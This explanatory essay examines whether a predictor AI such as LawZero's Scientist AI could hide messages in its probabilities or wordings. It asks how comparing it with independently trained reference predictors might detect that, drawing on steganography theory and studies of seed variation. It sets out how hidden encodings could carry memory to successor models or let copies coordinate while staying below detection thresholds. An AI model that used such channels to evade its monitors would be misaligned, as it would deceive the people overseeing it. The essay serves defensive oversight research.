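# Detecting hidden encodings in an AI predictor by comparing it with independently trained predictors

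## A predictor that could hide messages, and the idea of checking it against others

Some AI safety researchers want to build a pure predictor, an AI system that only answers questions with probabilities and explanations. Its answers could still carry hidden messages. For example, it could use a rule to shift its probabilities up or down by a hundredth, or to choose between two equally good wordings. Anyone who knew the rule could then read a message that ordinary users would not notice. A systematic pattern like this is an *encoding*. The *receiver* is whoever can read it, whether a person, another model or a later copy of the same model.

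One proposed way to look for hidden encodings is to train other predictors independently for the same task, ask them all the same questions, and look for differences that ordinary randomness in training does not explain. The model being examined is the *checked predictor*, and the others are *reference predictors*. No one appears to have published a full-scale trial of this check on a frontier model. The evidence about it comes from the theory of hidden messages, studies of how much repeated training runs differ and which mistakes models share, and small experiments.

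### The Scientist AI

LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit co-led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is working on a predictor of this kind called Scientist AI. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (LawZero, 2026) explains why. Today's models learn by imitating human text and then by earning rewards for answers that users approve, and both steps can leave a system with goals that nobody chose and that may not be visible in its answers. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical account.

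The core of the design is a neural network, the Predictor, that estimates a *Bayesian posterior*. That is the probability a statement deserves once someone has started from a prior (its probability before the evidence) and updated on all the evidence by the rules of probability. Suppose a bag holds either seven red balls and three white ones, or three red and seven white, and that both cases are equally likely at the start. Someone draws one ball, and it is red. The mostly red bag yields a red ball 70% of the time and the other bag 30% of the time, so the posterior probability of the mostly red bag is

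(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.70.

Nobody's wishes enter the calculation. Anyone with the same prior and the same evidence who calculates correctly gets the same 0.70.

Bengio and colleagues want that kind of number for any true-or-false statement that people can express in plain language, mathematics or code. They write P(y | x) for the posterior probability of statement y in context x, given the training data, and Q(y | x) for the network's estimate of it. Computing the exact posterior would take far too much computation, so Q can only approximate it. They call Q "honest" if its answers depend on the prior, the data and the type of model, and not on the effects the answers will have. An honest answer can still be wrong, for instance because there is too little data.

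Two training rules are meant to keep Q honest. First, the developers rewrite the training text to separate established facts from claims. For example, "the Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain source said so on a certain date, so the network has to explain the claim instead of learning to repeat it. Second, training never rewards the network for the effects of its predictions on the world, a property LawZero calls consequence invariance.

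The Predictor works with two other components. One of them, the Explainer, proposes statements that might bear on a question. If the question is whether a conjecture follows from some axioms, the Explainer might propose a sketch of a proof. The Predictor then assigns probabilities to the statements in the sketch, and the system averages over several such proposals. People can also read the statements as an explanation. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, calls the Predictor the estimator and the Explainer the generator, and requires strict neutrality only of the estimator. It allows the generator to produce misleading or self-serving arguments as long as a neutral estimator judges them.

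The last component, the Scaffold, is ordinary code that controls what leaves the system. Before releasing a number, it uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the release. If release would raise the estimated risk by a set amount or more, the Scaffold withholds the number. LawZero calls this use of the Predictor a Guardrail and hopes to apply the same Guardrail to other developers' AI agents.

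All this is still a design. Bengio and colleagues state what rewriting the training text must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it, and Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way.

### What a hidden goal could still do

LawZero argues that this kind of training will very rarely produce a dangerous Predictor, but describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. There is still reason to check because, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, a network may represent things internally that it never puts into words. Researchers call the problem of extracting this information *eliciting latent knowledge*, and the Scientist AI design only partly solves it. Training could in principle leave an *inner optimizer* in the network's weights, meaning a learned process that selects outputs because they serve a goal, while the network's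 explanations stay generally coherent.

Bengio and colleagues argue that such an optimizer would have to leave a trace. Either its goal-seeking shows up in the explanations, where people can audit it, or it must "sustain a coherent pattern of predictive deviations" on questions that matter to the Guardrail. In a 2025 conference talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio gave the example of predictions biased to make engineers give the system more computing power. In a longer example from the 2026 paper, the Predictor serves as Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to severely harm many healthy users, the Guardrail would have to repeatedly misjudge its turns as safe, over long conversations with different people.

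These are cases of steering, which requires deviations large enough to change a decision. A predictor can send a message with much smaller deviations, because the receiver only has to notice them.

A hidden message does no harm by itself, but it could supply things that the design tries to withhold, such as memory. The Predictor is stateless, meaning it keeps no record of earlier questions, and Bengio and colleagues count this as a protection against strategies that need persistence. But the design lets developers add observations from after deployment to the data for a later training run. Those observations could include released answers, so messages hidden in one model's answers could reach its successor. Hidden messages could also let copies of the Predictor coordinate. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a second instance of Scientist AI could filter out harmful questions before the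 first one answers them. Two copies of one network would be especially well placed to exchange hidden messages, because each can compute what the other would honestly have answered. Bengio and colleagues state their safety theorem for a single Predictor and leave the interaction of several to future work, so it does not cover this case. Nobody has reported either behaviour in a predictor of this kind, but the design does not rule out either.

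### The prisoners and the warden

*Steganography* is the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one so that nobody notices it. Encryption alone hides a message's content but not its existence. The standard illustration of steganography is the prisoners' problem, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Two accomplices in widely separated cells want to plan an escape. They may exchange letters, but the warden's trustees carry them, and the warden will pass a letter only if its whole content is open to inspection and looks innocuous. The warden allows letters at all only in the hope of slipping in a forgery. The prisoners therefore need a way to prove that a letter is genuine and a hidden channel that works in full view of the warden.

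Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, traced the problem to schemes for verifying a nuclear test ban, in which a third party, the "host", could decrypt every message to check that it contained the agreed data and nothing more. Simmons showed that a sender could cheat the host by using two secret encryption keys, if a message encrypted with either key decrypted to the same text. The sender uses one key to send a 0 and the other to send a 1. The host decrypts the message and finds exactly the text it expected, which itself conceals nothing, but the receiver works out which key the sender used and gains one bit. Simmons found more room in two digital signature schemes. Of every three bits those schemes transmitted, one carried the message, one authenticated it and one did neither, so a hidden message could fill the remaining third.

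The same trick works with a probability. Suppose the honest answer is 0.70, and the predictor reports 0.69 to send a 0 and 0.71 to send a 1. A receiver who knows the honest value can read one bit from the answer. A thousand such answers carry a thousand bits, enough for about 125 characters of plain text. The user can treat 0.69, 0.70 and 0.71 as the same number for nearly every practical purpose. Explanations can also carry hidden bits. For example, an even number of words in a sentence could stand for 0 and an odd number for 1.

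A predictor has more room to hide a message when its answers contain more digits. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to a longer 2011 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, warns that letting a question-answering AI give a probability to three significant figures makes a secret message more likely. A system that can only answer "yes", "no" or "undetermined" can send at most about 1.6 bits per answer. One that can choose among a thousand probabilities can send at most about ten bits, although only the last digit or so can carry a message inconspicuously. With coarser answers, users need more follow-up questions to learn the same amount.

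The proposed check depends on a difference between the shifted probability and Simmons's cipher. In Simmons's scheme, both ciphers decrypt to exactly the same text, so the host has nothing to find. Simmons noted that detecting the channel could be as hard as breaking the cipher, and cryptographers have since proved broader results of that kind. A shifted probability, however, changes the answer itself, so a warden who knew that the honest answer was 0.70 would notice a report of 0.71. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for an interesting question, so the check uses the reference predictors as a substitute.

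### Comparing a predictor with others

Proposals to use AI systems to check each other predate Scientist AI. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* includes a proposal to ask several slightly different systems the same question while preventing them from communicating, so that a lie succeeds only if they all happen to tell the same one. Eric Drexler argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that collusion among question-answering systems gets harder as the systems become more numerous and diverse and have fewer ways to communicate. Both proposals mainly address deceptive answers. Detecting an encoding requires a finer comparison, because answers of 0.69 and 0.71 would normally count as agreement.

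Bengio and colleagues do not propose this check. The closest they come is a protocol for refuting their own claim that dangerous Predictors are rare. It involves repeating the training many times from independent random starts, then searching for dangerous Predictors among those that reach a similar training loss. The protocol does not include comparing the Predictors' answers with each other.

In outline the check has four steps.

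1. Train reference predictors for the same job. They may differ from the checked predictor only in their random seed, or also in their data or their developer.
2. Put the same questions to all the models, in the same context, and let no information pass between them. It helps to pick the questions at random after the checked predictor has answered, as *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends for any test of such a system, because a model that can recognise a test question may answer it differently.
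3. Measure the gap between the checked predictor and the reference predictors on each question.
4. Ask whether ordinary causes explain the gaps.

A *random seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights and the order of the data. A given connection in the network might start at 0.03 with seed 1 and at −0.11 with seed 2, and training might begin with record 512 in the first run and record 87 in the second. The two finished models differ a little, even though the recipe and the data are identical. Training again with seed 1 reproduces the first model if the hardware and software add no randomness of their own.

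For the third step, plain subtraction of probabilities is a poor measure because it treats a change from 0.70 to 0.71 the same as one from 0.98 to 0.99. The first hardly matters, but the second halves the chance that the event fails to happen. *Log-odds* correct for this. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). They rise from 0.847 to 0.895 in the first case, an increase of 0.048, and from 3.89 to 4.60 in the second, an increase almost fifteen times as large. LawZero's Guardrail also uses log-odds to compare the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it.

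The *KL divergence* measures, in bits, how far one probability distribution is from another. For a yes-or-no question with honest probability p and reported probability q, it is

p log₂(p/q) + (1−p) log₂((1−p)/(1−q)).

This is also the average penalty, under a logarithmic scoring rule, for reporting q when p is right. If the right probability is 0.70, the penalty is 0.12 bits for reporting 0.50 and about 0.00035 bits for reporting 0.69 or 0.71. So the predictor in the example loses roughly a three-thousandth of a bit of accuracy for each bit of hidden message.

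That small loss is in slight tension with LawZero's reasoning. Bengio and colleagues describe the coordinated deviations of a hidden optimizer as high-loss behaviour, which training penalises. This is plausible for deviations that repeatedly push estimates of harm below a threshold, but much less plausible for shifts of a hundredth, at least if the training objective resembles a logarithmic score. Perfect training would remove those shifts too, since LawZero requires an objective that reaches zero only when every answer equals the posterior. Real training leaves some error, which could contain an encoding.

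Checking predictions against outcomes is a weak test for the same reason. If events to which the predictor gave 0.71 occur 70% of the time, someone would need about 8,400 resolved questions before the discrepancy reached two standard errors. A reference predictor immediately gives a probability to compare with the 0.71, rather than a yes-or-no outcome that comes later, but that probability may not be precise enough to reveal such a small discrepancy.

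### Four sources of a gap

Suppose three reference predictors answer 0.68, 0.70 and 0.72 to a question, and the checked predictor answers 0.71. The *residual* is the checked predictor's log-odds minus the average log-odds of the reference predictors on the same question, here 0.895 − 0.848 = 0.047. The reference predictors that answered 0.68 and 0.72 are each about 0.095 from that average, twice as far as the checked predictor. This spread among honestly trained models is the *baseline disagreement*, and a residual on a single question proves nothing if it is well inside that spread.

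Four things can produce a residual. One is honest error, which comes from poor data or too little computing power. It can be systematic, as when a model that has seen little about a subject puts all its answers on that subject too close to 0.5. Another is random variation, which comes from the seed. Retraining the model with a different seed changes this variation, while a systematic error will tend to come back.

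Better knowledge also produces a gap, sometimes a large one. If the person in the bag-of-balls example puts the red ball back, draws again and gets red a second time, a predictor whose data include both draws should answer 0.84, while reference predictors whose data include only the first draw should answer 0.70. All of these answers are honest, yet the residual is 0.85, about eighteen times the shift that carried a hidden bit. Treating large gaps as suspicious would therefore flag the best-informed model and miss the one with the encoding.

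The remaining source is the encoding itself. The shift it causes, the *encoded deviation*, depends on both the message and the question. If the message looks random, the shifts go up and down like noise and may average out to zero.

A single answer can contain all four. For small effects on the log-odds scale it is reasonable to think of them as adding up:

residual ≈ honest error + random variation + better knowledge + encoded deviation.

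Each term here is a difference between the checked predictor and the average of the reference predictors, which have errors and gaps in their own knowledge. If the reference predictors carried the same encoding and message, subtracting their average would remove the encoded signal. The person running the check sees only the sum of the terms, and has neither the message nor the rule that ties the last term to it. The receiver can pick out the last term because they have that rule.

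## What can and cannot be seen by comparing a model with a reference

A warden who inspects outputs for hidden messages is running a statistical test to decide whether the sender is innocent or hiding messages. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) therefore measures a scheme's security by the KL divergence between the probability distribution of innocent outputs and that of outputs that carry messages. A scheme is ε-secure if this divergence is at most ε. If it is zero, the two distributions are identical and the scheme is perfectly secure, because no test on the outputs can beat guessing.

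### From a divergence to a number of answers

The warden can raise a false alarm about an innocent sender or miss a guilty one. Call the probabilities of these errors α and β. Cachin's definition limits both through a general fact, which is that processing data never increases the KL divergence between its possible sources. Any detector, however clever, just turns outputs into a "yes" or a "no". The probability of "yes" is α for innocent outputs and 1−β for outputs with messages, and the divergence between those two yes-or-no distributions cannot exceed ε:

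α log₂(α/(1−β)) + (1−α) log₂((1−α)/β) ≤ ε.

If the warden tolerates no false alarms (α = 0), the formula reduces to log₂(1/β) ≤ ε, so β is at least 2^(−ε). Filler gives the same bound in a dissertation on hiding messages in digital images. When ε is 0.001 bits, a warden who sees a single answer will miss the message at least 99.93% of the time.

More answers make detection easier because the divergences of independent answers add up. After n answers the total divergence is nε, and the rate of missed detections, β, can fall as low as 2^(−nε). To cut β to 1%, nε has to reach log₂(100), or about 6.64. At 0.001 bits per answer, that takes about 6,600 answers.

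This figure is a minimum. The Chernoff–Stein lemma shows that the best detector approaches the same rate in the long run, where its chance of missing the encoding halves about once every thousand answers. It does worse over a limited number of answers. If the encoding shifted every answer in the same direction against normally distributed noise, the warden would need about 15,600 answers to keep false alarms and missed detections to 1% each.

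Cachin's definition assumes a warden with unlimited computing power. *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, first presented in 2002) adapts it to wardens with limited computing power. The warden queries a source that either hides messages in its outputs or produces innocent ones. The warden knows the innocent distribution and the hiding method, and chooses the messages, but doesn't know the secret key. The warden's advantage is the difference between how often they report hidden messages when there are some and how often they do when there are none. A scheme is secure if no warden with a given amount of computing time and number of queries can get more than a tiny advantage.

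Hopper and colleagues proved that such schemes exist if the sender can sample from the innocent distribution and if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. The innocent outputs also have to vary. If the most likely sequence of outputs has probability 2^(−ℓ), a general-purpose scheme that hides more than ℓ bits in such a sequence becomes detectable. If the output never varies, ℓ is zero, so such a scheme can't hide even one bit without becoming detectable.

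### Sampled text and reported numbers

A language model usually writes by sampling. At each step it gives every possible next word a probability, and the software picks one at random. If "big" and "large" each have a probability of one half, a hidden bit can make the choice instead of a random number. As long as the sender first scrambles the message with a key so that its bits look random, readers will see each word half the time, exactly as they would in text with no hidden message.

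Schroeder de Witt and others (2023) proved that hidden messages in sampled outputs can be perfectly secure by Cachin's definition, meaning that the divergence between the distributions of outputs with and without a message is exactly zero. Zamir (2024) proved a computational counterpart for language models: without the key, nobody with realistic computing power can tell responses with a hidden message from the same model's ordinary responses. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) point out in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* that the hidden message doesn't lower output quality.

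Such schemes work because the sender knows the innocent distribution. A language model computes the distribution of its own next word at every step. By contrast, *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a review of the field, notes that nobody has perfect knowledge of the statistics of digital media such as photographs, so every practical scheme for hiding messages in them is imperfect. In *Steganography breakthrough could be a gift for hackers*, a trade-press article, the developers of de Witt's method suggest that statistical methods may already be unable to detect hidden messages, at least when the detector has only the public messages.

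A warden with access to the models themselves has more evidence. Kalai and colleagues show three AI-generated pictures of a horse in a meadow, one of which encodes a made-up credit card number. Nothing in the pictures reveals the encoding. But the model that made the encoded picture assigned it a much higher probability than the other two models did. This kind of difference is the basis of consensus sampling, which releases an output only if several models assign it similar probabilities.

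Reported probabilities are different because a predictor can calculate them deterministically, giving 0.70, for example, every time someone asks the same question in the same context. Such a predictor makes no random choice that could carry a message, so it has to change the number to send one. A warden who knows the number an innocent predictor would report can detect the encoding from a single changed answer. An innocent predictor would never give that answer, so the KL divergence is infinite.

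This is consistent with the small divergence of 0.00035 bits between 0.71 and 0.70 as forecasts, because that divergence measures how well a forecast fits events, while Cachin's divergence compares the reports themselves.

In practice the warden doesn't know the honest answer, and only this uncertainty can hide the message. Likewise, *Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015), a review of covert radio, notes that a transmission can't be hidden if the warden's own channel has no noise. For a predictor, the equivalent of noise is the range of numbers an honest predictor might plausibly have reported.

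The difference between text and numbers is less clear in a system like Scientist AI, which averages over several explanations that its Explainer proposes. If the Explainer samples these explanations at random, the final probability will vary slightly from run to run, and the system could hide a message in that variation by influencing which explanations are sampled. Operators could prevent this by choosing and recording the random numbers themselves, so that anyone could rerun the calculation and get the same answer.

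### How much fits into the noise

Suppose honest predictors' answers to a question scatter around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.2 in log-odds, so that about two thirds of them fall between 0.66 and 0.74. Suppose also that the warden knows this distribution exactly. The checked predictor moves each of its answers up or down by 0.048 in log-odds, or about 0.01 in probability, depending on the next bit of a random-looking message. This leaves the average unchanged and raises the standard deviation from 0.200 to 0.206.

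That slight widening is the only trace the encoding leaves in the distribution of a single answer. The divergence is about 0.0011 bits per answer, so the warden needs at least 6,000 answers to cut missed detections to 1%. The divergence falls with roughly the fourth power of the shift, so if the shift is halved, the warden needs about sixteen times as many answers.

A warden who keeps collecting answers will eventually find the shifts, however small they are. To stay hidden over a longer run, a sender has to make the shifts smaller, which also makes the message harder to read. The result is the *square-root law*, which says that the amount one can hide securely is "asymptotically proportional to the square root of the space" available (Ker, 2010, *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*).

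Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, proved the law for numbers hidden in normally distributed noise, which is the closest case to a shifted probability. In the argument below, a is the typical shift and s is the standard deviation of the noise.

1. The warden's evidence per answer is proportional to (a/s)⁴, so n answers give evidence proportional to n(a/s)⁴.
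2. To keep that total below a fixed limit, the sender has to shrink (a/s)² in proportion to 1/√n.
3. A receiver who faces the same noise as the warden gets information proportional to (a/s)² from each answer.
4. Over n answers the receiver therefore gets an amount proportional to n × 1/√n = √n.

Suppose the sender wants the warden's false-alarm and missed-detection rates to add up to at least 90%, where pure guessing gives 100%. The formulas of Bash and colleagues then allow about 0.2√n hidden bits in n answers, or 20 bits in 10,000 answers and 200 in a million. The sender and receiver also need to share a secret codebook beforehand.

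Experiments support the law, but on images rather than predictors. Ker and three colleagues tested three ways of hiding messages in digital images against four detection methods. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008), they reported that capacity closely followed the square root of the number of pixels, N. Vlasov repeated those experiments in a later student project at Oxford and found that √N log N, which grows only slightly faster than √N, described capacity better.

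The square root law has exceptions, and *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises treating it with caution. It doesn't apply when the sender can match the innocent distribution exactly, as with sampled text. The hidden message can then grow in proportion to the length of the text. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) proves the law for sources where each element depends on the one before. It argues that imperfect schemes are worth studying because, in practice, neither side knows the innocent distribution perfectly.

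The derivation assumes that the receiver faces noise too. For a predictor, the most worrying exception is a receiver that is a second copy of the network, because it can compute the honest answer and subtract it. Bash and colleagues note that if the receiver's channel has no noise, the sender can transmit an unlimited amount of information, since a number with endless digits can hold any message. The number of digits in the answers then sets the limit. With three digits, the checked predictor could shift its answers by a thousandth and still send one bit in each. In the example above, a warden who looked only at the spread of the answers would need more than 50 million of them to notice. Rounding every answer to two digits forces the shift back up to a hundredth and reduces the number of answers needed to about 6,000.

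### When the reference is another model

All these figures assume a warden who knows exactly how honest answers are distributed. The proposed check uses a few reference predictors instead, which makes the encoding harder to detect even if the references are perfectly honest. Their answers also scatter around the right answer, and the residual includes that scatter as well as the checked predictor's. With the same shift and spread as before, the minimum number of answers rises from 6,000 to about 10,400 with three reference predictors and about 23,000 with one. Adding more reference predictors reduces their share of the noise but not the random variation in the checked predictor itself, so the number never falls below 6,000.

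Steady differences between honest models cause more trouble than scatter does. Suppose the checked predictor has slightly better data on some subject, and its honest answers there are all 0.05 higher in log-odds than those of the reference predictors. This shift is about the size of the encoded one, but always goes in the same direction. Measured against the same spread of 0.2, it adds about 0.045 bits of divergence per answer, forty times as much as the encoding does. A warden would notice it within about 150 answers, even though better data is its only cause. The divergence between a model and a reference therefore includes both the encoding and honest disagreement, and the disagreement can easily be the larger part.

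Divergences add up only when the answers are independent, and one model's answers to a hundred questions about the same country's economy probably share many errors. If they do, 6,600 answers could contain much less evidence than the formula suggests.

The warden also has to know how large the honest spread is. In the example, the encoding widened it by only 3%. If the warden knew the honest standard deviation only to within 5% and looked only at the spread, they could not tell whether a standard deviation of 0.206 included an encoding, however many answers they collected. The sender would then not need to shrink the shifts over time, and the square-root law would no longer hold. Bash and colleagues describe this effect in radio, where random changes in the noise level permit a steady hidden rate because the warden has no constant baseline. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (ZivariFard,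 Wang and Ashikhmin, 2026) also lists a warden's uncertainty about the channel's statistics among the known ways around the law.

With a constant shift of 0.048 and a spread of 0.2, even a receiver who faces the full noise can extract about 0.04 bits from each answer, or about 400 bits from 10,000 answers. Under the square-root law, the same number of answers would yield 20 bits.

### Whether a trustworthy reference exists

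*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) questions whether anyone can find a suitable reference for the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. Cachin's and Hopper's definitions, and the detection methods built on them, need a known distribution of innocent outputs. To collect samples of innocent reasoning, someone would first have to know which pieces of reasoning contain no hidden messages, which is what the detector is supposed to find out.

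Anwar and colleagues argue that a reference taken from another model may not show what is normal for the model being tested, because normal reasoning varies a great deal between models and training methods. They also describe comparisons of log-probabilities across models as brittle, hard to interpret and sensitive to differences in style. Strange wording isn't a reliable sign of a code either. OpenAI's o3 model produced reasoning with very odd word choices, and nobody knows whether they were a code or a harmless product of training. Text with a hidden message can also look entirely ordinary. Anwar and colleagues therefore measure a "steganographic gap" instead of using a reference distribution. The gap is how much more a message helps a model that may know the code than a comparable model that doesn't.

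The objection is convincing for explanations in words. Two good explanations of the same forecast may share no sentences, so a difference between them is very weak evidence of a hidden encoding.

 

Numerical predictions are easier to compare than written reasoning because they have a common target, the Bayesian posterior, which doesn't depend on whether any predictor is hiding messages. This removes part of the circularity, since an honest answer can be defined without referring to hidden messages, whereas innocent reasoning is just reasoning without one. Differences in style are also much less of a problem, because two models that give probabilities for the same yes-or-no question use the same units, however differently they write.

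As in the bag-of-balls example, though, a reference predictor has exactly the same target number as the checked predictor only if the two share the same data and prior. The comparison also depends on trusting that the reference predictors don't carry the same encoding, which no definition of honesty can guarantee.

Even a perfectly shared target fixes only the centre of the distribution of honest answers, not its width, and in the worked example the encoding showed up in the width. About 5,000 comparable honest answers would be enough to estimate the standard deviation to within 1%, which is precise enough to detect a widening of 3%. But the answers have to be comparable, and honest predictors will presumably agree much more closely about arithmetic than about next year's elections. For numerical answers, then, the objection of Anwar and colleagues still applies in a narrower form. The warden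 knows what honest predictors are aiming at, but has to measure how far they usually miss it and how that varies between questions.

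## How much honestly trained predictors disagree

The worked example assumed that honest answers scatter with a standard deviation of 0.2 in log-odds. For a real check, the standard deviation has to be measured for each type of question.

### Building a baseline

The most direct way to measure baseline disagreement is to train several models with the same data and recipe but different random seeds, then ask them all the same questions. For each question, the tester records the gap in log-odds between every pair of models. Five models make ten pairs, so 1,000 questions yield 10,000 gaps.

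The tester then sorts the gaps by type of question and keeps the whole distribution for each type, because two types can have the same average gap but different distributions. On one type the models might always differ by about 0.1, while on another they might almost always agree but occasionally differ by 2. A gap of 1 would be very strange on the first type but fairly ordinary on the second.

A gap between two models is a little wider than a residual, which compares one model with an average. If each model's answers scatter independently with standard deviation s, the gap between two models has a standard deviation of √2 × s, or 0.28 when s is 0.2. The residual against the average of three reference predictors has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1/3) × s, or 0.23. The tester can avoid converting gaps to residuals by treating each honest model in turn as the checked predictor and computing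 its residual against the others.

Ten pairs from five models also provide less evidence than ten unrelated pairs would, because each question gives only four independent pieces of information about the spread, one fewer than the number of models. Estimating the standard deviation to within 1% takes about 5,000 such pieces, so a tester with five models would need about 1,250 questions of each type, and more if the models' errors are correlated across questions.

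### What a different seed changes

The best evidence on seeds comes from Pythia, a family of small open language models trained on the Pile, a large collection of English documents. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to the family, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In these runs, the seed also affected how the software packed the documents into training sequences.

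At a given size, the models' accuracy on multiple-choice tests was mostly similar across seeds, but their individual answers often differed. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ended at about 0.5. On a test where two models would agree by chance a quarter of the time, this means they gave the same answer to about 62% of the questions. These models are weak, and stronger ones would probably agree more often, if only because they would more often be right.

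Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared probabilities instead of final answers. They used models trained from five random seeds at each size and 4,662 tokens (words or pieces of words) of held-out text. At each position they computed the KL divergence between two models' next-token probabilities, then averaged over pairs of models and positions. They repeated this at points throughout training and found four phases.

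For the first 16 or so training steps, every model gives all tokens nearly equal probability, and little changes. From then until about step 256, the models learn how common each token is and become much more alike. They then begin to use context, each in its own way, and diverge sharply until about step 2,000. After that, they slowly converge again until the end of training.

The models' average prediction error falls through all four phases, so models can become more accurate and less alike at the same time. A developer therefore can't assume the baseline shrinks whenever the predictor improves.

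In the last phase, the larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. This gives some reason to hope that frontier predictors would agree more closely, but 410 million parameters is far below frontier scale. Van der Wal and colleagues mention an earlier set of ten seeds at 7 billion parameters, but its checkpoints are not public.

The averages also hide large differences between tokens. Models with different seeds agreed fairly well on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but on rare tokens they disagreed more after training than before. Fehlauer and colleagues found that divergence on individual tokens ranged from 0.013 for the word ending "ptions" to 2.87 for the fragment "LEY", with values near 0.41 in the middle of the ranking. For a predictor, the counterpart of a rare token is presumably a subject with little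 training data, so a large gap between honestly trained predictors would be least surprising there.

One of the further tests is closer to a yes-or-no forecast. Each model divided its probability between a grammatical and an ungrammatical version of the same sentence. The models' disagreement went through broadly the same phases as before.

### Seeds compared with other differences

In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the seed on the same scale as other differences between models. They had each model assign a probability to each of 10,000 passages from the Pile, averaging 972 bytes, and estimated the KL divergence between two models from how differently they scored the passages. The divergence is given in bits per byte, and one byte is roughly one letter. For comparison,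 the text has an entropy of about 0.71 bits per byte, roughly the unpredictability that remains for the best model.

| Difference between the two models | KL divergence, bits per byte | Models compared |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | about 0.1 | Pythia, 410 million parameters |
| Size | 0.15 to 1.7 | Pythia, 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters |
| Fine-tuning | 0.40 (median) | 66 pairs of a base model and its fine-tuned version |
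| 8-bit quantization | 0.44 (median) | 50 widely downloaded models |
| Different model type | 2.2 (median) | Random pairs drawn across all model types |

Fine-tuning is further training for a particular purpose. Quantization stores a network's weights with fewer bits to save memory. In the table, a new seed produces the smallest difference and a change of model type the largest. This rough order is informative, but because each row uses a different set of models, the table doesn't show that quantizing a model changes it four times as much as retraining it with a new seed. Testing that would require quantizing the same Pythia models.

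Even predictors that differ only in their random seed disagree by 0.1 bits per byte. Over a passage of average length, this adds up to about 100 bits, so someone with both models could usually tell which one generated the passage. Differences between predictors are therefore easy to find, and finding one doesn't show that either predictor contains a hidden encoding.

The results also show why a baseline needs the whole distribution. The median divergence after fine-tuning was 0.40, but the mean was 1.5 because a few pairs differed enormously. A tester who knew only the median would think such large differences impossible, while knowing only the mean would lead them to expect too much disagreement from most other pairs.

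### Two faulty training runs

In two of the nine new seeds at 410 million parameters, numbers 3 and 4, the training loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) suddenly spiked, and final accuracy was unusually low. Van der Wal and colleagues found no other outliers of this kind among the 50 runs at all five sizes. Statistics of the two models' weights began to differ from those of the other runs long before their test scores fell.

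Kishino and colleagues could see the problem in the outputs alone, because seeds 3 and 4 were much further from the other seeds than the other seeds were from each other. They left both out of their estimate. Fehlauer and colleagues included seed 3, so four of their ten pairs at 410 million parameters involve a faulty run, and their figures for that size probably overstate ordinary disagreement.

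A comparison with reference predictors would have flagged both models, although neither was hiding anything. A large gap can simply mean that training went wrong, so the tester should check the tested predictor's training record before looking for a hidden message.

The tester also has to decide whether to keep faulty runs in the baseline. Keeping them makes the baseline so wide that it could hide a real encoding, but excluding every model with odd answers makes it so narrow that honest predictors will look suspicious. It seems safer to exclude runs only for reasons visible in the training record, such as a loss spike, and to set the rule before anyone sees the answers.

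### Disagreement and error

Machine-learning researchers already train sets of networks that differ only by seed, called *deep ensembles*, to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed them as an easy way to do this. The networks' average serves as the prediction, and the user has reason to trust it less where the networks disagree.

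The disagreement rate between training runs equals their error rate if the ensemble of all possible runs is *calibrated*. This means that among questions to which a fraction q of the runs would answer "yes", "yes" is the right answer to a fraction q. Two runs picked at random disagree on such a question with probability 2q(1−q). A random run wrongly answers "yes" with probability q(1−q) and wrongly answers "no" with the same probability, so its error rate is also 2q(1−q). With q = 0.9, both rates are 18%.

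*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) proved this result and tested it on image-recognition networks. Earlier work had found the match between networks trained on separate datasets, and in the 2021 experiments it held even when both networks used the same data and differed only in their random seed. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), a thesis that covers the same result, points out that the proof does not depend on the type of model, the training algorithm or the source of the test questions.

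The result's dependence on calibration is a serious limitation. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, showed that calibration can get worse as disagreement grows, which is when the result would be most useful. Checking calibration on new data also requires the right answers, and the method was attractive because it seemed not to need them.

For forecasts, the equality can fail completely. Suppose every honest predictor gives an event the correct posterior probability of 0.70. If each has to choose "yes" or "no", they all choose "yes" and never disagree, but they are wrong 30% of the time. The result still suggests that baselines will be wider on subjects where models make many avoidable mistakes. But a tester can't infer the baseline's width from an error rate, or take close agreement as a sign of accuracy, particularly when the models share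 their errors.

### Equally accurate models that differ on individual cases

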